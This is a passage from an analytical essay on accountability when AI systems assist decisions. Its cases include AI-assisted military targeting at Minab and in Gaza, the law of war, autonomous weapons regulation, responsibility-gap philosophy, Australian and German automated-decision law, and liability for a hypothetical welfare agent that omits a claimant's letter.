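Two building companies that want a quick answer about an unpaid invoice may find AI arbitration worthwhile. But the award is usually private, and American courts can set it aside only on narrow grounds such as fraud or bias, not for an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law. Consent would mean much less if a company put the AI arbitrator into the standard terms of a phone contract or a job offer. It would mean even less in a criminal court, where a defendant in jail who is offered a hearing with an AI next week or with a judge in six months may take the AI just to get out sooner.

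## Who answers for a military strike planned with AI?

Unlike a defendant in an American jail, who can expect a hearing, people in a building on an army's target list get no notice and no chance to say that the army has made a mistake. The only checks before the attack are the army's own. Those checks failed on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The American military had used the AI-based Maven Smart System to plan its first strikes.

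### Weapons that choose targets and software that suggests them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own once someone activates it. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored target description, so its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. These weapons don't have to use AI. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

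Maven helps people find targets, rank them and plan attacks, and a commander then decides whether to strike. Israel's Lavender marks individuals as suspected militants, and the attack is again left to people. A strike planned this way is an AI-assisted decision, like the refusal an official signed after reading a language model's summary of Ruth Hallam's bank statements.

Diplomats working on military AI have focused mostly on autonomous weapons. But in the two best-known cases of civilian deaths linked to military AI, Gaza and Minab, people approved the strikes.

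### From a satellite image to a strike

The US military calls the path from first sighting to attack the "kill chain". Maven began in 2017 as a project to label drone footage. The data company Palantir later built it into a platform that combines data from more than 150 sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Maven draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and recommends a weapon for each target. It also proposes which unit should attack and from what direction, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

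| Step | What AI can do | Who is responsible for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Collect sensor data | Label objects in images | Intelligence agencies |
| Nominate a target | Combine sources and rank sites | Analysts and targeting staff |
| Choose a weapon | Recommend a unit and munition | Military planners |
| Review the law | Assemble the file the lawyer reads | A military lawyer, who advises |
| Approve the strike | Pass the request up the chain of command | The commander, who decides |
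| Attack | Guide the missile to coordinates that people chose | The launch crew, under orders |
| Assess the damage | Help compare images from before and after | Intelligence analysts |

The commander formally decides whether to approve a strike, but rarely has time to repeat the work behind that decision. Political leaders can change the rules on how senior the commander must be. The Trump administration lowered the level of authorization for lethal force, according to current and former officials who spoke to Allam (2026) for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*.

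The software mainly speeds up targeting. Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, Tom's Hardware reports, and one Army corps used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per target. Nobody has shown that a unit works at that rate, and the two figures may describe different uses of the system. But they suggest that human checking could quickly become the slowest step, which commanders would be tempted to shorten.

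Some of the earlier steps may no longer involve people, which would leave no analyst to notice when something in a report looks odd. In March, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June, according to a report reposted on SoylentNews.

The Pentagon has made Maven hard to remove. In March the deputy secretary ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it long-term funding, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026). By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to an official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Harper (2026) reported the same month, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that more than 100,000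 personnel now use it.

### What the law of war requires

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs how states fight, matter most here. Distinction means forces may aim attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm a commander expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as doing everything feasible to verify the target and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

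Suppose a commander orders a strike on a school that he believes is a naval headquarters. He does not intend to attack civilians, and his proportionality calculation is worthless because it assumed a military advantage that did not exist. The central question is therefore whether his staff took adequate precautions, which depends on whether they could have found out what the building was and whether they tried.

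A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, including their mistakes, and owes reparation when they break the laws of war. Usually, nobody has to prove what any individual was thinking. So even where philosophers would see a responsibility gap among the people and machines involved, the state is still legally responsible.

Criminal guilt is personal and much harder to establish. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This works well for a general who ignores reports of soldiers shooting prisoners, but it is hard to apply when software makes a wrong recommendation. Software cannot commit a crime, and the analyst, the lawyer and the launch crew may all have acted in good faith on the same false record, so there may be no subordinate's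 crime for the commander to answer for. A prosecutor could instead charge the commander for ordering the attack, but would have to prove the commander's own state of mind.

### Lavender: 20 seconds per person

In April 2024, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) described how Israel had used AI in Gaza, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The AI system, also called Lavender, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. In the first weeks of the war, officers could adopt its lists without checking the raw intelligence behind them. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), one officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

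At that pace, one officer working eight hours a day could have approved the whole list in 26 days. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for everyone it marked, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Confirming that a target was male would have caught hardly any of these errors, since most of the people wrongly marked were presumably men.

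According to Nordot, the officers also said the army allowed strikes on junior militants that would kill 15 or 20 civilians, and sometimes accepted as many as 100 civilian deaths to kill a commander. People set those limits, and under them even a perfectly accurate Lavender would have led to many civilian deaths, much as correct arithmetic produced false debts under Robodebt.

The army disputed this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that its output was not a list of people whom officers could attack. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently, and it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

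The accounts of six anonymous officers cannot establish what every unit did, and the army's description of its rules does not rebut the allegation that officers were skipping the checks. Both accounts could be true if the written rules required an examination and busy officers spent 20 seconds on it. Records of when officers opened and approved each file could show how long they spent, but the army has not published them.

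### What investigators found about AI at Minab

The Pentagon has not released its investigation of the Minab strike. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials involved in the inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Before the war, that outdated listing went into Maven with the records of other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

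The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, work on the target lists took minutes instead of hours. Some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed.

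Investigators listed this overreliance on AI among the causes, along with the rushed schedule and cuts to the teams that worked to prevent civilian harm. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine, though the rules did not require them. The officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school.

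The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the evidence does not establish that AI independently chose to attack the school. The evidence also does not show that Maven misread an image. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and old data. Their account fits the later one about overreliance, because staff can trust software too much even when it works as designed. Staff apparently assumed Maven would do a check it had not been built to do, and the people who might have done it were gone.

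The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that runs inside Maven, is less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Neither account connects Claude to the Minab file.

AI might also have prevented the strike. Software can compare ten years of satellite images for every site on a target list far faster than analysts can. The Los Angeles Times reports that Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, and that it has already caught some anomalies. That claim comes from a person familiar with the work, and the function's error rate is unknown. An army that treated the absence of a flag as proof that a target was sound would repeat the Minab mistake.

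### Mistake or recklessness?

On 17 September 2026, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission said the failure to check the target went beyond negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

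The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, but the officials who described the Pentagon inquiry spoke of an outdated classification. An outdated entry among a thousand others suggests that nobody looked closely, but a report about a particular commander means that someone had considered this building recently and had more reason to check it.

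As reported, the finding of recklessness is against the United States, not any individual. A criminal case would need a person who knew about the risk and went ahead. The officer who approved the strike might have seen a target labelled "Revolutionary Guard facility", with no objection from a lawyer and hundreds of other targets waiting. That officer could plausibly say that nothing in the file gave cause for doubt. The prosecutor would have to show that the officer knew that the records were often out of date or that staff had skipped the usual checks.

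More senior people knew about the staff cuts and the shortened schedule because they had ordered them. Those decisions made errors more likely throughout the campaign, but a court would still have to connect them to this strike and find that the people who made them understood the danger. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which is a stricter test than recklessness.

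Holding people accountable for military strikes was difficult before AI. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members, but none faced criminal charges, and the head of U.S. Central Command said that "war crimes" usually referred to intentional acts. The Pentagon punished no one for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

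AI could make proof harder, because a commander can now point to a recommendation that everyone else accepted too. It could also make proof easier, because software like Maven could record when someone last updated an entry, who opened it and how long they looked. If the screen had displayed "last verified 2016" beside the school, approving the strike without a further check would have been much harder to defend. After Minab, commanders have also had a very public warning about relying on Maven to catch old intelligence, which limits what they can claim not to know.

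### Who can still demand an explanation?

In Michigan, people falsely accused of fraud could sue the state, though it took years. The families in Minab have almost no way to do the same. American courts generally refuse to hear claims over combat abroad. Congress has authorised the Pentagon to make voluntary payments to the families of civilians its forces kill, but families cannot demand them. The evidence is secret, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

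International courts offer little more accountability. The United States, Israel and Iran do not belong to the International Criminal Court, so a case there would ordinarily need Iran's consent or a referral from the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. A treaty once let Iran sue the United States at the International Court of Justice, but the United States ended it in 2019. The UN mission could investigate and publish its findings, but they are not binding. The State Department dismissed them and noted that the United States had left the Human Rights Council.

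That leaves institutions inside the United States. The military's own inquiry began in March and has been nearly complete for several months, according to officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff the report would not come out before the November elections. The Pentagon had apparently not published it by early December, nine months after the strike. By comparison, it published a redacted report on the Kunduz strike in less than seven months.

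Congress has more power than anyone else to force an answer. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in October. According to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), Thomas Massie, a Republican, had already introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited Minab. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. A fixed date would be harder to avoid, because the 30 days start only once the report is complete and the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on.

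Even American military families struggle to get answers. An Iranian drone killed six US Army Reserve soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. In November, a general briefed at least three of the families on the Army's investigation, in one case for about three hours, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Several relatives still complained of a lack of accountability. But they could question someone with authority, which Bovens's definition requires and the parents in Minab cannot do.

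A military can reasonably keep some of this information secret. Publishing how it finds targets could help an enemy hide, and naming an analyst could put that person in danger. Neither reason prevents the Pentagon from confirming who fired the missiles or saying when someone last checked the record of the destroyed building.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often read it that way. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where an autonomous weapon may operate, for how long and against what sort of target.

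Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military uses them. Some systems are exempt from this review, including human-supervised ones that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers, and the 2026 defence act declares targeting and launch authorization to be "inherently governmental" functions, according to the report on SoylentNews.

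Maven recommends targets for people to approve, so the directive's special review of autonomous weapons does not seem to cover a case like Minab. The Pentagon still has to test its software, but Hegseth has halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing, according to the same report, which cites the Brennan Center for Justice.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026. More than 100 states wanted a binding agreement, but the convention works by consensus, so a few countries could block it. Russia dragged out the talks and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів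 в ООН* (2026). ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Israel as a third main opponent.

The countries agreed to develop an instrument over the next two years. Government experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, although the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

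The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which works to protect people in armed conflict, was less satisfied. It regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

The United States has long argued that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise. The first argument has some merit, since the attack on the school was unlawful under existing law. But the law of war judges an attack mostly by what people knew and what checks were feasible. A court has less to judge when an operator did not know what a weapon would hit than when a commander chose a building. A ban on unpredictable weapons would address that problem before anyone died. Autonomous functions may also make attacks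 more precise, but states that make this argument should publish tests that support it.

### Who may limit the military's use of AI?

In early 2026, Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage or spying.

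Courts have given different answers on whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

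The government has a serious argument that it, not the supplier, should set the limits on how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander needs to know that a supplier won't withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation. A company could also impose limits that most citizens would oppose. But Anthropic knows a good deal about where its model is unreliable, and a supplier can normally refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier without calling Anthropic a security risk.

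The majority's reasoning could also apply to companies that, unlike Anthropic, did not ask for limits. Palantir employees keep Maven running inside Centcom's headquarters, so Palantir presumably has some ability to affect military operations too.

Those limits would not have protected the school in Minab, because people approved that strike. The courts are deciding whether the government lawfully punished a company that asked for the limits, not whether the limits are wise. Congress could settle that larger question by legislation. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would settle part of it by prohibiting the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorization and from using AI for domestic mass surveillance. These are close to the limits Anthropic wanted, but they would apply to every supplier and come from elected legislators.

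## Who is responsible when an official, a company and an AI agent each did part of the work?

Laws that limit what an army does with AI do not settle who deserves blame when several people and a program each contribute to a disaster. After the Minab strike, the analyst, the staff who relied on Maven and the officials who had cut the review teams could each blame someone else.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, and Bovens uses the same phrase. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they caused and whether they could have acted differently. He rejected two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the organisation as a whole.

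### One missing letter

Suppose that in Ruth Hallam's case, an agent now assembles the city's housing benefit files and an official decides each claim. Hallam, whose brother lent her 400 to repair her car, sends her bank statements and a handwritten letter from him confirming the loan.

In early April the vendor replaces the language model inside the agent with a newer one. The new model does better on most tests but skips handwritten pages more often. The vendor emails the city's IT department about the change, but nobody there tests the agent again. Two weeks later the agent builds Hallam's file and leaves out the letter. Daniel Osei, the official, has 40 files to close that day, or 12 minutes for each. He reads the summary, sees an undeclared deposit and signs a refusal. Hallam goes without 600 a month for five months until she wins an appeal, and she pays her landlord 250 in late fees.

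"Responsible" can mean several things. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but deserves no blame. An employer who did nothing wrong may still owe compensation for an employee's mistake, and a minister may have to explain an error made before she took office.

| | Helped cause the loss? | Deserves blame? | Owes compensation? | Must explain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Yes | No, on most views | No, it owns nothing | No, but its log is evidence |
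| Osei | Yes | Perhaps a little | Rarely in person | Yes, to managers and the appeal body |
| Manager who set the quota | Yes | Probably | Rarely in person | Yes |
| Vendor | Yes | Yes, if it tested carelessly | To the city, if the contract provides for it | To the city |
| City | Yes | Disputed | Yes, at least the unpaid benefit | Yes, to Hallam and the public |

The blame column is the hardest to fill in. Osei could argue that any colleague would have signed the same file. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects this excuse because every colleague could use it, and then nobody would be responsible. Osei's better excuse is that he did not know the letter existed. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. This helps Osei more than his manager, who should have expected mistakes of this kind even if she did not foresee this particular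 omission. Anyone who gives officials 12 minutes to read 40 pages of statements should expect some of them to read only the summary.

Philosophers also dispute whether an organisation can deserve blame. Thompson thinks the answer makes little practical difference, since a court can fine an organisation either way.

Still, the individual faults may look too small for the harm. Even if the update spoiled 1,000 claims, the people involved made only ordinary mistakes, none of which seems as bad as leaving 1,000 households short of rent. Thompson accepts that individual responsibility has limits. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think philosophers reach such conclusions too quickly, mainly because of their method.

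### The responsibility gap

In the many-hands problem, several people are each partly at fault. With machines that learn, there may be nobody at fault at all, according to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between courses of action.
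2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control as long as the machine works as its manual describes. If it does not, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible. Society must give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap.

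One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. In a footnote, however, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

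That concession covers much of what public agencies do with AI. Hallam's city could have known that the agent would drop some letters, even though it could not have known that hers would be one of them, and it chose to rely on the agent anyway. The step about learning also fits her case badly, because the agent did not rewrite its own rules. The vendor replaced the model on a known date, and the city could have tested the new one before using it. Agents that keep notes from earlier tasks are closer to what Matthias had in mind.

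Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons and also considers whether the machine itself could be responsible. He imagines a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could not control its choices, and the commander who sent it did not pick the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

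As far as anyone knows, the agent in Hallam's case cannot suffer a punishment either. Retraining it would protect later claimants but would not give Hallam the satisfaction of seeing a wrongdoer punished.

### Is there really a gap?

Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) disputes the claim about control. Commanders who decide whether to send a weapon have some control over whether it does harm, even if they do not choose its targets, and being in command can make them morally responsible. This is broader than the legal doctrine of command responsibility, which requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. The head of Hallam's housing department is in a similar position to these commanders, because she decides which claims the agent may prepare and what officials must check. Himmelreich's reply is convincing where she could have foreseen the type of error, but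 weaker where no reasonable test would have found the fault.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible involves several practices, such as demanding answers and correcting behaviour, and that people can adapt them to new technology. Engineers can correct an agent, but Hallam needs answers, and a model's explanation of why it left out a letter may not match the real cause.

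In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks when these gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them. If the city pays Hallam, explains the error and fixes the agent, all that is missing is a person to blame. Blame makes people careful, but so can a fine or the threat of losing a contract. A victim might reasonably want someone to admit having wronged her, but there is no wrongdoer if everyone took proper care.

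Some responsibility gaps may even be welcome. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that when every option wrongs somebody, it can sometimes be worth handing the decision to a machine to relieve people of the burden of making it. A housing officer with one flat and two families in equally desperate need, for example, must turn one family away and live with having done so. A lottery would relieve the officer too, and the city could explain it more easily. Hallam's claim was not a tragic choice, because there was a correct answer under the regulations and she was given a wrong one.

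These replies do not prove that someone is to blame for every harm. An agent might pass careful tests, work under sensible supervision and still lose one letter in 50,000. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame for that, just as nobody may deserve much blame when a conscientious clerk drops a letter behind a cabinet. The city could still pay compensation and explain what happened, so this kind of gap is narrower than Matthias feared. It looks wider in his account because he mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together.

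### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, organisations often find someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes an arrangement in which the nearest human, who had little control, takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

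One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They lost control. Much of the public criticism fell on them rather than on an automated system that had given them so little practice.

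The person in a crumple zone may deserve some blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

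Osei is at similar risk because he has a formal duty to check and little chance of doing it well. He had 12 minutes, no warning that a page was missing and a manager who counted closed files. If the city disciplines him but keeps the quota and the untested model, the next official will probably make the same mistake. Brazil's rule that judges are entirely responsible when they use a private language model is fairer in this respect, because a judge, unlike Osei, can choose not to use one.

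### Does a computer's letter count as a decision?

Hallam can usually challenge a result in court only if the law recognises it as a decision. An official letter may not count as a decision, as a taxpayer in Australia discovered.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which he asked it to cancel. In December 2014 an officer entered some information into a computer template, which produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. It stated that the tax office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115, including interest. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest.

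In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges read the letter as Pintarich had, as an offer to settle the whole debt, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision generally needs both a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that people might see the result as unfair but thought such cases were unlikely to arise often.

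Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought an authorised official should not be able to disown an apparent decision by citing his private thoughts. He also wrote that the legal concept of a decision "cannot be static" when machines increasingly decide without human thought. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, also doubted that the problem would stay rare, citing a news article that had listed 29 Australian legal provisions allowing computers to make decisions. Australia's highest court declined to hear a further appeal.

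The case left open whether agencies can always go back on their letters. Pintarich's lawyers also argued that the letter had created a contract and that the tax office could not break a promise he had relied on, but they raised these arguments only after he had lost at trial, and the court refused to consider them so late.

Osei's refusal would count as a decision under the majority's test because he reached a conclusion, even though his file was incomplete. If the agent had sent the refusal itself, and no statute covered it, arguably nobody would have decided Hallam's claim. She could ask a court to make the city decide, but she might have no refusal to appeal. If the agent had approved her claim by mistake, the city might have been able to disown the approval. An agency can therefore be in a stronger position if its officials don't read the letters it sends.

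Australian statutes can attribute a computer's decision to a person. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells departments that software needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. The statute must also name the person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. It usually says that the computer's decision is "taken to be made" by that person, often a minister or the head of the agency. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of Australian legislation that authorised automated decisions, with uneven safeguards. Such a provision settles who must defend a decision in court, but it settles very little about blame, because a chief executive may "make" thousands of decisions that she never sees.

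Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgment. The decision is an official act even if nobody considered the case. For social benefits, however, software may decide unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. When software decides, the authority must take account of relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated process would miss. Hallam's letter contains that kind of fact, so a German authority that lost it would have broken this rule, no matter whose fault the loss was.

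New Zealand expanded automated welfare decisions in May 2026, and its minister said they would cover only cases that need no discretion (New Zealand Government, *Improving welfare system efficiency*, 2026). Australia has since gone much further. A 2026 bill on its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disabilities, allowed computer programs to exercise discretion, make an evaluative judgment or form "a state of mind". Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, said that as far as they knew, this was unprecedented in Australian law. They wanted the bill to make clear which officers were legally responsible for each decision.

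Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) explains that an earlier amendment had added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises the last round of changes, which concerned other matters. The power to automate judgments therefore appears to have survived. In effect, Parliament has let a program supply the mental process that was missing in *Pintarich*. This is a legal fiction, like a company's intention, and it is useful if it stops an agency from disowning its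 decisions. A court may find it harder to apply when a claimant argues that the program's "state of mind" rested on the wrong considerations.

### Whom could Hallam sue?

Hallam's appeal gets her the 3,000 in benefit that the city owed her. The 250 in late fees is harder to recover because she would have to claim damages.

Under sovereign immunity, people can sue a government for damages only as far as it has consented. The US Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many negligence claims, but generally only over the negligence of government employees. It excludes claims over policy choices, misrepresentation and the negligence of independent contractors. An AI agent is not an employee, so a claimant against a federal agency would probably have to show that a person had been careless in testing or supervising it. A decision to buy the agent might count as a policy choice, but ignoring the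 agency's own rule that staff must test every update probably would not. States and cities have their own rules, and Michigan's victims had to go to the state's highest court to establish that they could sue. In Germany, the state generally pays in place of an official who breached a duty, but the claimant usually has to show fault.

Hallam would also struggle to win a claim against the vendor. She has no contract with it, and American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. The European Union's new product liability directive would not help her, because it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data.

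American contractors can sometimes share the government's protection. The Supreme Court has shielded contractors who carried out work that the government had validly authorised, and makers of military equipment who followed a precise, government-approved design and warned the government of dangers they knew about. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), however, it held that a contractor accused of breaking both federal law and the government's instructions could not claim immunity. By the same logic, a vendor that swapped the model without approval could hardly argue that it was following the government's instructions.

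The contract between the city and the vendor may matter more than any of these rules. It may contain an indemnity clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses, and a cap on how much the vendor must pay. Suppose the update spoiled 1,000 claims. The city compensates each household for 250 in late fees and spends 150 on reopening each file, for a total of 400,000. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of 200,000, taxpayers pay the other half. An indemnity clause can also require the city to cover claims against the vendor, so if Hallam won against the vendor, the city would pay. US federal agencies generally cannot make such open-ended promises, because the law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided.

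### Three remedies

The city could give one person responsibility for the agent. Suppose it appoints Priya Nair to approve every change of model and lets her delay any change until her staff have tested it. If the April update goes live untested, the city council knows to question her. Thompson proposes overseers like this, whose job is to find and fix flaws in how an organisation works before they cause a disaster. He wants them to be independent and knowledgeable, and admits that these requirements conflict. The person who knows the agent best probably works for the vendor or in the department that depends on the agent.

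Nair's post would improve on the Australian practice of attributing decisions to an agency head, because she would have a specific task she could fail at. But she needs the power to say no. If the vendor can change the model without her consent, she would, like Osei, take the blame for something she doesn't control, only in a more senior job.

Strict liability would make the city pay for wrong refusals without proof that anyone was careless. Hallam would have to show only that she was entitled to the benefit and that the refusal cost her 250. She would not need to find out who dropped the letter, which she would struggle to do. The rule would also give the city a reason to take care, since a 20,000 test costs far less than 250,000 in compensation.

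Taxpayers would fund that compensation, as they did after Robodebt, and officials might face no consequences. If strict liability covered only AI errors, a cautious agency might also avoid AI that makes fewer mistakes than its staff, so the rule should cover human errors too. It would be odd for Hallam to get her 250 if an agent lost her letter but nothing if a clerk did. The city could still pay quietly and explain nothing, so strict liability cannot replace Nair's duty to answer questions.

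Vendor liability puts pressure on the company that changed the model, which is best placed to find out why the model skips handwriting. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, calls for enforceable accountability that covers vendors' AI as well as agencies' own. The city could insist on advance notice of updates, the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one, and no liability cap for changes it did not approve. The vendor would probably charge more, and some small companies might not bid. Liability also has to outweigh the contract's other incentives, which would be difficult under a payment formula like WISeR's, where companies earn money from refusals.

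The three remedies work best together. The city should pay Hallam first and then recover what it can from the vendor, so that Hallam does not have to wait for the two organisations to settle their dispute. Meanwhile, Nair should explain to the council what went wrong. The city still needs records showing which model was running, whether the letter reached the agent and which pages Osei opened. Without them, the city can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the city's scanner, and Osei could be held responsible because no one else is named on the refusal.

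## Can a human reviewer catch the AI's mistakes?

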